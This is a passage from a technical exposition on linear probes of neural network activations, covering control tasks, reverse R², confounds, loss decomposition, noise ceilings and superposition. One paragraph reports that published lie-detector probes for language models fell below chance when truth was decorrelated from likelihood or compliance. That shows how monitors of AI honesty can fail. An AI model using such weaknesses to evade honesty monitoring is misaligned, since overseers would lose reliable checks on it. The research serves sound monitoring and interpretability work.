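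The labels are arbitrary, so ELMo cannot have learned them. A readout can predict them correctly on test sentences only by identifying each word from the activations and having memorized its label during training. It can only guess the labels of words that never appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang define a readout's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

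| Readout from ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network is only 0.1 points better than the linear readout at parts of speech, but it is far better at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear readout has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it also learned most of the random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a penalty on the weights could each make the neural networks more selective at parts of speech with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such readouts, did not help consistently.

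Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang fitted linear readouts to ELMo's two main layers and to a layer with random weights placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Layer | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

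The readout from the second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the readout from random weights. But the control task shows that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the readout there must rely more on grammatical information computed by the network. This inference is reasonable, but selectivity does not measure how much accuracy would remain without memorisation, because a readout that could reach 65% on one task by memorising need not be memorising on another.

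Most designed concepts are numbers rather than labels on words, but control tasks can be adapted to them. A control task for the praise count could count words from a random list whose words are as common as the praise words. If a linear readout recovered the random count from a layer as accurately as the praise count, the layer would be preserving the words in general.

### Why untrained networks do so well

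The concept of a mixed review, where the reviewer liked either the food or the service but not both, was impossible to read linearly from h₁ and h₂. A single unit with arbitrary weights is enough to change that. Let r = max(0, 0.6h₁ + 0.9h₂ − 0.5), which gives 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for reviews A to D. Then

mixed = 1.4h₁ + 2.6h₂ − 4r

is exactly right for every possible review. Nobody trained the unit to detect mixed reviews. It only had to bend the activations, and almost any bend in the right region would have worked.

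With many random units, the same thing happens to almost any smooth concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a proof based on earlier work on random features. Write ψ(x, ω) for the output of one unit on input x, where ω stands for its randomly drawn weights. Suppose that the concept is some weighted average over all the units that could have been drawn:

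c(x) = average over ω of β(ω)ψ(x, ω)

Now draw d units and give unit i the readout weight β(ωᵢ)/d. The readout's prediction is the mean of d independent terms, each of which has c(x) as its expected value. As in any random sample, the error shrinks as d grows:

expected squared error ≤ K²B²/d

Here K is the largest possible size of a unit's output, and B² is the average of β². If K is 1 and B is 3, the expected squared error with a thousand random units is at most 0.009. Adding more random units can make the residual as small as one likes.

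B is small for smooth concepts, which change gradually with the input, but it can be enormous for concepts that change abruptly, and those need far more units. The proof also shows only that good weights exist. A researcher must still find them from a limited number of examples, and may find poor ones when there are more activations than examples. So the argument doesn't establish how well a readout from an untrained network of ordinary size will do on a given concept, and the only way to find out is to fit one.

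### Reverse predictivity

A trained network and a wide random one may both give a small residual even though their activations are organised very differently. At one extreme, the concepts account for nearly all the variation in the activations, which Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model. At the other, the concepts can still be read out, but they account for only a tiny part of the variation, and the rest is unrelated to them and has a complicated, curved structure.

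To tell these apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards and predict the activations from the concepts. Let c be the list of all the concept values for an input. With a matrix W and a constant vector m chosen by least squares,

reverse R² = 1 − mean‖h − Wc − m‖² ÷ mean‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation vector. This is the share of the activations' total variance that the concepts explain linearly. Neuroscientists use the same pair of regressions to compare networks with brains, as in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026).

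If a layer has 768 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, and 12 of them are exactly the concepts of interest, an ordinary readout has an R² of 1 for each concept. But the reverse R² is only 12/768, or about 0.016.

A small number of concepts can never explain all the variance of a high-dimensional layer, so reverse R² needs a ceiling. If r of the concepts are linearly independent, their predictions vary along at most r directions, and the best they could do is to capture the r directions with the most variance:

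ceiling = (v₁ + … + vᵣ) ÷ (v₁ + … + v_d)

Here v₁ to v_d are the variances of the principal components, from largest to smallest, and d is the number of activations. In the example, the ceiling is also 0.016, so the concepts reach the largest share they could, even though they are a tiny part of the layer. Both the raw figure and its ratio to the ceiling are therefore worth reporting.

#### A simulation

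Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measure on a case where they knew the answer. They drew two numbers at random, turned them into 256 cosine waves with random frequencies, and fed these to a small network. They left some copies of the network with their random weights and trained others to recover the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without a penalty on large weights.

At a width of 1,024 activations, the ordinary R² was 1.000 for every network, trained or not, so it could not distinguish them. Reverse R² was 0.99 for the networks trained with the penalty, 0.78 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained ones. The penalty raised reverse R² because reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty is smallest when the two numbers account for most of the variance.

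#### Drawings of people and animals

They then studied DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabeled images. They made 10,000 simple drawings in each of two styles, one showing an underwater scene and the other a Western scene. Each drawing contains four people and two animals, and the concepts are the 12 numbers that give the positions of these six figures.

| | DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
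| R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Half of the apparent advantage of training in the first row comes from using the same penalty for both networks. The untrained network's activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the penalty constrained its readout much more. Tuning the penalty separately for each network doubled the untrained network's R² to 0.66 and barely changed the trained network's. Many published comparisons with untrained networks could contain this mistake, which always favors the network with larger activations.

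After tuning, the trained network still has an advantage, which is larger in reverse R², at roughly tenfold. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 between their two extremes because training increased the share of activation variance that the positions account for, but they still don't account for most of it. Within the DINOv3 family, moving from the smallest to the largest version they tested raised ordinary R² from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered reverse R² from 0.26 to 0.17.

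In the raw-input baseline, a linear readout from the drawings, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the networks. The reverse R² for the pixels was 0.17, or 0.42 of its ceiling, while DINOv3 reached 0.31 of its ceiling averaged over both styles. Position is easy to read from pixels because each person and animal moves only within its own lane. DINOv3 thus kept information that an untrained network of the same design partly lost, but it did not make the positions easier to read than they already were in the pixels.

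#### Limits of the measure

Reverse R² is also no higher for trained networks than for untrained ones on some simpler images. On dSprites, a collection of plain shapes, it was 0.09 for DINOv3 and 0.61 for the untrained version, even though the trained network was much better on ordinary R² (0.42 against 0.16). When an image contains one object on a plain background, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. They therefore also account for much of the variation in the activations of a random network that stays close to its input.

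The result can also depend on how researchers encode the concepts. An angle, for example, can be encoded as a single number or as a sine and a cosine. Kutluozen and colleagues compared the reverse R² of trained and untrained versions of two networks on three image datasets, using three encodings. In four of the six combinations of network and dataset, the sign of the difference was the same under all three encodings. In the other two, it depended on the encoding. For DINOv3 on the 3D Shapes dataset, the trained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's under one encoding and 0.08 higher under another.

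They also note that a low reverse R² rules out a linear world model of the chosen concepts but no other kind of structure, and that a high one does not prove that a network has learned anything. They add that concepts stored along low-variance or overlapping directions, or along a curve, contribute little to the measure. For a single designed concept such as king safety, reverse R² will nearly always be low, because a network that plays chess well has to represent much else. I would treat it as a description of how much of a network's representation a set of concepts accounts for, not as a test that a good readout has to pass.

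### Transfer to new conditions

A more demanding test is to fit the readout under one condition and apply it under another. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted readouts on one drawing style and tested them on the other, after subtracting each style's mean activations. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. DINOv3's lead over the untrained network was about the same within a style (0.40) as across styles (0.42). Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their best evidence that DINOv3 represents position independently of style.

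Correlation ignores errors of scale, so it can make transfer look better than it is. Without rescaling, the R² across styles was −58.8. With a different summary of DINOv3's final layer, and with the predictions rescaled on half of the new drawings, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. The effect of training also varied by network. An untrained version of CLIP, another vision network, transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34 in correlation), and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one.

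Transfer can also fail completely even when the residual on an ordinary test set is small. In *World Properties without World Models*, readouts fitted to places on all continents but one gave a negative R² on the continent left out, whether they used Llama-2 or fixed word vectors. This test is severe because the held-out coordinates may lie outside the training range. Still, it shows that an R² of 0.88 on a random split doesn't mean the readout will work in unfamiliar regions.

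*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a clearer success. It uses pairs of sentences in which a mild word changes the moral character of an act, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone. The pairs came in four types, which shared almost none of these words. A readout from the language model OLMo-2 1B, fitted to three of the types, was right 84.8% of the time on the fourth, compared with 59.8% for a classifier based on word counts. Recognising particular words cannot explain that difference, so the readout must be using something more general.

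### When almost every readout succeeds

In large networks, high scores are now so common that they hardly distinguish one concept from another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looked for 108 arithmetical concepts, such as carries and partial products, in three language models doing addition and multiplication. Of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept, 89% passed the paper's test of decodability. This lenient test required only that average activations differ between values of the concept by more than chance.

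Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found the same with a stricter test. He fitted readouts to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, to tell whether a Python term such as "for" was used as code or only appeared in a string, a comment or a name. Median accuracy over 164 terms was 65% in the untrained model, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint he examined, and 99.9% at the end of training, two trillion tokens later. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50%. The controls show that training made these distinctions readable, but the readouts' accuracy gives almost no information about what the model learned after that first checkpoint.

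Reblitz-Richardson saw a similar plateau. Readouts that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones reached about 95% accuracy by training step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. Word counts alone reached 86% on the same sentences. He proposed replacing accuracy with a measure of how much random noise can be added to the activations before the readout fails. In raw units, this noise level kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Most of the change vanished once he adjusted for the overall size of the activations, so a replacement for accuracy also needs controls.

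For numerical concepts, the residual loss is more useful than R² when R² is close to 1. R² values of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical, but the second leaves a tenth as much squared error as the first.

### Confounded concepts survive the controls

A small test residual is most informative when the readout clearly outperforms the strongest baseline computed from the input, an equally well-tuned readout from an untrained network, and a readout trained on a control task. In that case, training has made the concept, or something closely correlated with it, easier to read linearly on inputs like those tested. Only interventions can settle whether the network uses it.

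It is hard to rule out that the readout is picking up a simpler quantity correlated with the designed concept. If the correlation is 0.95, reading the simpler quantity alone gives an R² of 0.90. The other controls will not detect this. Training may well have made the simpler quantity easier to read too, so the readout would still outperform readouts from the input and the untrained network. It would also outperform the control task, because the simpler quantity is not random.

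For the map coordinates in *World Properties without World Models*, the simpler quantity is each place's country. Using the average position of a country's places as the prediction for each of them gives an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, which is higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true coordinates was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Most of the apparent geographic knowledge could therefore be knowledge of which country a place belongs to.

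A readout can also mix the two quantities, as Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be the target and N a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and let the score be T + 0.5N. The score is 1 or 1.5 when T is 1, and 0 or 0.5 when T is 0, so it separates the two groups perfectly. Yet changing N alone moves the score half as far as changing T alone. R² penalises the mixture, but if N agrees with T in 90% of a balanced set of examples, the score still predicts T with an R² of 0.96 after rescaling.

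Klein measured the effect on real restaurant reviews. He fitted linear readouts to two language models to tell whether a reviewer liked the service. In 90% of the training reviews, the opinions of the food and the service agreed. He then tested the readouts on pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food. Among readouts of Qwen2.5-7B that were as accurate as the best one, this edit moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. Accuracy did not reliably predict which readouts were most affected.

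The problem came largely from the examples used to fit the readout. When Klein balanced the training reviews so that opinions of food and service were uncorrelated, most of the consistent shift disappeared, although individual scores still changed. He also tested another nuisance, the use of words like "I" and "my", which is almost unrelated to opinion in ordinary reviews. When he selected training reviews in which it was correlated with negative opinions, the readouts responded to it too.

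This is a serious problem for readouts meant to monitor a model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined published readouts designed to detect when a language model is lying. Most of them separated lies from truth with scores of 0.86 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But several of them fell below chance when the test made truth negatively correlated with how likely a statement was and with whether the model was following its instructions. They had apparently been tracking likelihood or compliance instead of truth.

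The best remedy is to test on examples where the concept and its likely confounds disagree. Klein found that choosing readouts by their performance on such examples made them less sensitive to the confound wherever readouts chosen the usual way were sensitive to it, with little loss of accuracy. Such a test is impossible if one concept determines the other. In any multiplication, for example, the product of the last digits determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry. In 23 × 17 = 391, that product is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives a last digit of 1 and a carry of 2.

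Kumar and colleagues dealt with such cases by removing the directions of related concepts from the activations and checking whether the evidence for the concept's own geometric pattern, such as a helix, got stronger or weaker. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the pattern seemed to come from the related concepts. For the last digit of a product, the arithmetic implies this result. The test also depends on a list of related concepts that the researchers wrote in advance, so it, too, would miss a confound they did not list.

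## The separate sources of a large residual

A linear readout can leave a large test residual because the network has not learned the concept, because the layer holds the concept in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or because the researcher fitted the readout badly. The expected test loss is the exact sum of three terms, one for each of these possibilities, and only the first can reflect missing information.

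### An exact split of the test loss

Let μ(h) be the average value of the concept over all inputs that produce the activations h. No predictor that sees only h has a smaller mean squared error than μ(h). Let ℓ(h) be the best linear readout over the whole distribution of inputs, and let ĉ(h) be the readout that the researcher actually fitted. The residual on a test input is

c − ĉ(h) = [c − μ(h)] + [μ(h) − ℓ(h)] + [ℓ(h) − ĉ(h)]

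Squaring this and averaging over test inputs and training sets gives

expected test loss = mean (c − μ)² + mean (μ − ℓ)² + mean (ℓ − ĉ)²

The square also contains products of different brackets, but these average to zero. The difference c − μ averages to zero at every value of h, so its product with either of the other brackets, which depend only on h, also averages to zero. The difference μ − ℓ is the error of the best linear fit. It is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the activations, because otherwise adding a small multiple of that sum to ℓ would improve the fit. Since ℓ − ĉ is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, its product with μ − ℓ also averages to zero. The argument requires test inputs that are independent of the training examples and come from the distribution for which ℓ is the best readout.

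*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) derives the first two terms without assuming that any model is true, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the same split. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) analyses the third term, the excess error from fitting to a finite sample. We can call these three the information, nonlinearity and fitting terms.

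The information term is the variance of the concept that remains once the activations are known. If the concept is computed exactly from the input, this term is above zero only if the layer gives the same activations to inputs with different concept values. If the recorded values contain random errors, the variance of those errors adds to this term, because no activations could predict them.

None of the terms can be negative, so the expected test loss of any readout is an upper bound on the information term. A small residual therefore shows that little information is missing, but a large residual can occur even when none is missing.

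If a layer maps each input to different activations, the information term for a designed concept is exactly zero, however small the differences between those activations are. A network that had almost erased the concept would then have a large nonlinearity term, because the remaining relation between the activations and the concept would be too complex for any practical readout to learn. A claim that information is missing usually means that a stated set of readouts cannot recover it.

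### The same R² from each term alone

Suppose a₁, a₂, a₃ and z are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is

c = 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + 2z

If the four parts are uncorrelated, the variance of c is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The layer stores a₁, a₂ and a₃ as separate activations. What happens to z can differ:

| What the layer does with z | Information term | Nonlinearity term | Fitting term | Test R² |
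|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards it; z is independent of the activations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stores only a₁ and a₂, where z = a₁a₂ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stores it as a fourth activation, but the penalty is too strong | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |

In the first two cases, the data are unlimited and the fit has no penalty. The product a₁a₂ is uncorrelated with a₁, a₂ and a₃, so a linear readout cannot capture any of it, although the activations determine it exactly. In the last case, the data are also unlimited, but the fit has a ridge penalty of λ = 1.72. Each activation has a variance of 1, so the penalty multiplies every correct weight by 1/(1 + 1.72) ≈ 0.37. The readout therefore misses 63% of each contribution, which leaves a residual variance of 0.63² × 10 ≈ 4.

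Too few examples can produce the same fitting term. Suppose a concept is an exact weighted sum, with weight vector w, of 1,000 independent Gaussian activations with mean zero and equal variance. With 600 examples and no penalty, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly is the projection of w onto the span of those examples. On average, this projection has 600/1,000 of the squared length of w, so the expected test R² is 0.6, even though the training R² is 1.

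The terms add exactly, but they are not independent. Buja and colleagues show that nonlinearity makes the fitted weights vary from sample to sample even without noise, so a large nonlinearity term tends to increase the fitting term. They also show that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of inputs. For example, if a concept is the square of one activation, the best linear readout has an R² of 0.94 when the activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but an R² of 0 when the range is −1 to 1.

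### Too few examples or too strong a penalty

The fitting term is worth checking first, because the researcher can reduce it without learning anything new about the network. It can be large even in well-studied cases. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) splits the classification errors of linear probes on 169 vision networks in a similar way. In the older networks, most of the error came from classes that were hard to separate linearly. In the best networks since about 2020, the largest source was the probe's limited training data, even though the probes could use the whole ImageNet training set of more than a million labelled images.

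The amount of training data can reverse a comparison between two networks. With all the training images, a probe on SwAV was right 76% of the time and a probe on MSN 74%. With three images per class, the SwAV probe was right 37% of the time and the MSN probe 63%. A researcher with little data would have concluded that SwAV represents the classes much worse.

A learning curve is the basic check for too few examples. For comparisons between two layers or two networks, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) suggests running a pilot study and putting half the observed difference in performance into a formula that bounds the probe's generalization error. The formula can then be solved for the number of training examples needed. If the pilot shows almost no difference, there may be nothing to compare.

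Limited data and the penalty also interact. According to *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023), a ridge fit to a finite sample behaves in part like a fit to unlimited data with a larger penalty than the researcher chose. A λ that seems mild can therefore harm the fit more when there are few examples than when there are many.

To check the penalty, the researcher can refit with smaller values of λ and compare R² with the correlation ρ between the predictions and the concept. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, relate the two. When the predictions and the concept have the same mean,

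R² = 2ργ − γ²

where γ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the concept. In our example with λ = 1.72, the penalty shrinks all the weights equally, so ρ is 1 and γ is 0.37, which gives an R² of 0.6. A correlation this far above what R² suggests means that the readout found the right direction and got only the scale wrong. The comparison misses penalties that shrink some directions much more than others, because those lower the correlation too.

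### Rare concepts

A concept present in 1% of inputs gives only ten positive examples in a sample of a thousand, but R² can be low for a rare concept even with unlimited data. Suppose one activation equals the concept, 0 or 1, plus independent Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 0.25. The activation's means with and without the concept are then four standard deviations apart. If the concept is present in half of the inputs, its variance is 0.25 and the best linear readout has an R² of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. If it is present in 1%, its variance is 0.0099 and R² falls to 0.14, even though the activation responds to the concept in the same way.

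Most of this drop comes from the nonlinearity term. Predicting 1 when the activation exceeds 0.79 and 0 otherwise would give an R² of about 0.72 on the same inputs. For a rare concept, the AUC is therefore also useful to report. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and here it is above 0.99 whether the concept is rare or common.

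When positive examples are scarce, adding negative ones can improve the readout. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from the activations of language models. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) instead of an equal number raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.01. The gain was also only about 0.01 when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. A poor score from a handful of positives is therefore weak evidence about the network until the researcher has tried adding negatives and, if possible, collected more positives.

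### Noisy labels and the noise ceiling

People who rate how favourable a review is will not always agree, and no readout can predict their random disagreements, so these add to the residual. A program that counts words from a list doesn't add this noise, because it always gives the same count for the same review. Noise also limits how well neuroscientists can predict brain recordings from a network's activations, since the brain's measured response to the same picture differs each time. They estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given the noise in the data.

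Suppose each label is a stable value with variance S plus independent noise with variance N, and the researcher averages k labels per input. Averaging divides the noise variance by k, so

largest possible R² = S ÷ (S + N/k)

If S and N are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one label per input and 0.75 with three. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* uses an equivalent formula for brain recordings of people who saw each image three times.

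S and N are unknown, but repeated labels make it possible to estimate the ceiling. One method is to divide the labels for each input into two halves at random, average each half, and calculate the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Each half has more noise than the full average, so the estimate includes a correction:

estimated ceiling on R² = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 0.6, the ceiling on R² is 0.75, and the ceiling on the correlation is its square root, 0.87. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that researchers often treat the ceiling on R² as the ceiling on the correlation, which can make a model look closer to perfect than it is. With a ceiling of 0.75 on R², a readout with an R² of 0.6 explains 80% of the explainable variance.

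The estimate assumes that the raters differ only by random noise, but they may also differ consistently, for example if only some count "decent" as praise. Maier and colleagues prove that this method underestimates the ceiling for averaged responses in the corresponding case for brain recordings, where the signal itself differs between repetitions. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of repetitions. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. In our example, the interval would be 0.6 to 0.8. Errors that the raters share make the estimated ceiling too high, because the method treats them as signal.

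*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates a ceiling on model performance from how inconsistently people name the emotion in the same face. This separates the errors that a better model could correct from those that no model of the face could.

A score below the ceiling can come from any of the three terms, so it does not by itself show that the network lacks the concept. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues point out that the usual ceiling accounts only for noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data and no penalty. Noisy training labels also increase the fitting term, so the readout may need more examples than it would with clean labels.

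### Choosing the layer and the position

A concept may be easy to read at one layer and hard to read at another. Alain and Bengio's probes for image classes made fewer errors at deeper layers, which they attribute to training, because it forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Nothing forces a hand-crafted concept to be most readable at the last layer. Lee and colleagues review studies of language models in which readouts for sentiment and political perspective worked best in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, readouts for properties such as truthfulness and flattery worked best at the 15th layer.

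*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains that a linear probe underestimates the information in a layer, and that its estimate often peaks in the middle layers because it also depends on how linearly separable the activations are. The peak doesn't mean that the information first appears there, since layers cannot add information about the input. A low R² at an early layer therefore mostly reflects nonlinearity, while a low R² at a late layer could also reflect information that the network has discarded. The check is to fit a readout at every layer and choose among them on validation data.

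With a language model, the researcher also has to choose which token to read from. Language models divide a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation vector for each token at every layer. In most of these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a researcher reads the praise count at the tenth token of a review, any praise later in the review contributes to the information term, whatever the network computes afterwards.

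The activations at the last token can depend on the whole text, but the network may not carry all the information forward to them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that combining activations across a text can recover information that no single position retains. The usual ways to combine them are to take the mean or maximum of each activation over all the tokens.

#### What averaging does to the signal

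Averaging over tokens works badly when the concept appears at only a few of them. Suppose one token in a 50-token text carries the concept, and a readout at that token has an R² of 0.9. Along the readout's direction, the variance from everything else is then one ninth of the variance from the concept. Averaging over all the tokens divides the concept's contribution by 50, and so its variance by 2,500. If the other variation is independent from token to token, averaging divides its variance by only 50. The ratio of other variance to concept variance becomes 50 times larger, and R² falls to 1/(1 + 50/9) ≈ 0.15.

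Averaging activations may be the better choice for a quantity spread over the whole text, but it can still distort the concept. If each word of praise adds the same amount to some activation, the mean is proportional to the share of praise words, not their number. A readout of the count from the mean would then leave a residual when reviews differ in length, and using the sum instead would remove it.

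No single way of combining tokens has worked best for every concept in experiments. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested readouts for environmental, social and governance topics in text about companies. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance topics. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the maximum did worse than the last token in every comparison. For sentiment, the mean did better than the last token by 0.006 to 0.015 AUC in all three models, but these differences were not statistically significant. To compute the maximum, the paper applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token, so its result shows that this direction transfers poorly. A direction fitted to all tokens might have done better. A low score from one way of combining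 tokens is therefore a reason to try others and refit the readout for each.

### When the network weights the components differently

Many hand-crafted concepts combine several components, including some of the chess engine scores that researchers have looked for in AlphaZero. Their designers chose how much each component counts, and a network may have learned to weigh them differently.

Suppose the concept is c = s₁ + s₂, where the components are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network keeps only the combination t = s₁ + 3s₂. The variance of c is 2, the variance of t is 10, and their covariance is 1 + 3 = 4, so the best linear readout from t has

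R² = 4² ÷ (2 × 10) = 0.8

Suppose a concept is defined as s₁ + s₂, where the two components are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance, but the network represents only t = s₁ + 3s₂. The best linear readout of the concept is 0.4t, which leaves a residual of 0.6s₁ − 0.2s₂. The residual contains a fifth of the concept's variance, even though t depends on both components. If the network represented only s₁ − s₂ instead, R² would be 0, and a researcher might conclude that the network had learned nothing related to the concept.

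The residual arises because the layer has merged the components into one number. If it stored s₁ and s₂ along separate directions, the readout could choose its own weights and R² would be 1. Whether the merging destroys information depends on how the components are distributed. If they are Gaussian, many pairs of values give the same t, and the whole residual is in the information term. If each component is +1 or −1, the four possible pairs give t the values 4, 2, −2 and −4, so t identifies the pair exactly. R² is still 0.8, but the whole residual is now in the nonlinearity term.

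Correlation between the components makes the disagreement harder to see. If s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.5, R² rises to 0.92 with the same weights.

To detect a difference between their weights and the network's, researchers can fit a separate readout to each component. Readouts from t have an R² of 0.1 for s₁ and 0.9 for s₂. Researchers can also regress the composite readout's predictions on the components. The coefficients here are 0.4 and 1.2, which match the network's ratio of 1 to 3. In a layer with many activations, the ratio is harder to interpret because it also depends on how accurately the readout can recover each component.

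### What evidence of absence would require

Under Lee and colleagues' formal definition, a feature is linearly represented if at least one linear map meets a stated tolerance. To show that a feature is not linearly represented, a researcher has to show that every linear map fails to meet it. The researcher has to set the tolerance first, because "the layer does not represent praise" is untestable until someone decides whether an R² of 0.05 would count as representing it. If the tolerance is a minimum R² of 0.1, the whole confidence interval for the best readout's R² should lie below 0.1.

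The method must also be able to find the concept. A positive control should be similar to the target in rarity, label noise and number of examples, since a readout that finds a common, cleanly labelled concept may still miss a rare, noisily labelled one. Researchers can also plant a signal by adding a small multiple of the concept to the recorded activations along a chosen direction, then rerun the whole procedure. If the procedure misses a planted signal that should give an R² of 0.2, its failure to find the concept in the real activations cannot rule out an R² of 0.1. A planted signal tests sensitivity only to linear storage along the chosen direction, so it is best to repeat the test with several directions, including some with low variance.

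The search should cover every layer and all plausible token positions, including readouts from several at once in case the network splits the concept across them. Claiming that the information is absent, rather than just hard to read linearly, also requires testing nonlinear readouts. For each readout, the learning curve should have levelled off, and the noise ceiling should be well above the tolerance.

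Checking the network's behaviour can settle some cases with less work. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work in which a linear map recovered a country's capital from a language model's activations but did poorly at recovering a company's chief executive. The model had learned both kinds of fact well, so the large residual for chief executives could not have come from missing knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much it would show if a thorough search failed to find a concept. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) holds that the failure of all attempted probes is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The two positions are compatible if "all attempted probes" means a search like the one above, rather than one linear readout at one layer.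 The evidence for absence is stronger when there is an independent reason to expect it, as there was for pseudorapidity in the jet taggers.

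## Concepts stored in a form that a linear map cannot read

A linear readout can have a large residual even when the activations determine the concept almost exactly. Nearly all of the error then comes from the nonlinearity term, so more examples or a better penalty will not remove it. This can happen under superposition, when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is any quantity the network represents, whether or not it matches a concept people have written down.

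### Two features in one activation

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. A layer has a single activation, and two features share it with opposite signs:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. In our review network, f₁ might record whether a review mentions parking, and f₂ whether it mentions live music. There are four possible combinations:

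| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Best linear readout of f₁ | max(0, h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | p | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | p + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | p − 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | p | 0 |

Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p). The features are independent, so the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), and the covariance of h with f₁ is p(1 − p). For the best linear readout of f₁, this gives

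R² = [p(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The probability cancels, so R² is 1/2 however rare the features are. The best weight on h is 0.5, a compromise. A weight of 1 would recover f₁ in full but also add all of f₂ with the wrong sign.

The function max(0, h), known as a ReLU, does much better when the features are rare. It gives the right value of f₁ unless both features are present. In that case h is 0, and the ReLU predicts 0 instead of 1. The squared error is therefore 1 with probability p², and

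R² = 1 − p² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

R² is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and falls to 0.5 at p = 1/3. For more common features, the linear readout is better.

We can split the linear readout's error at p = 0.01 into the terms from the previous section. The information term is about 1% of the variance of f₁, because no readout can distinguish a review that mentions both topics from one that mentions neither. The rest of the error, 49% of the variance, is the nonlinearity term.

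As with other rare concepts, the linear readout's AUC is much higher than its R². At p = 0.01, the AUC is 0.995. For a yes-or-no concept, this gap suggests that the information is present but the readout lacks a simple nonlinear step to recover it.

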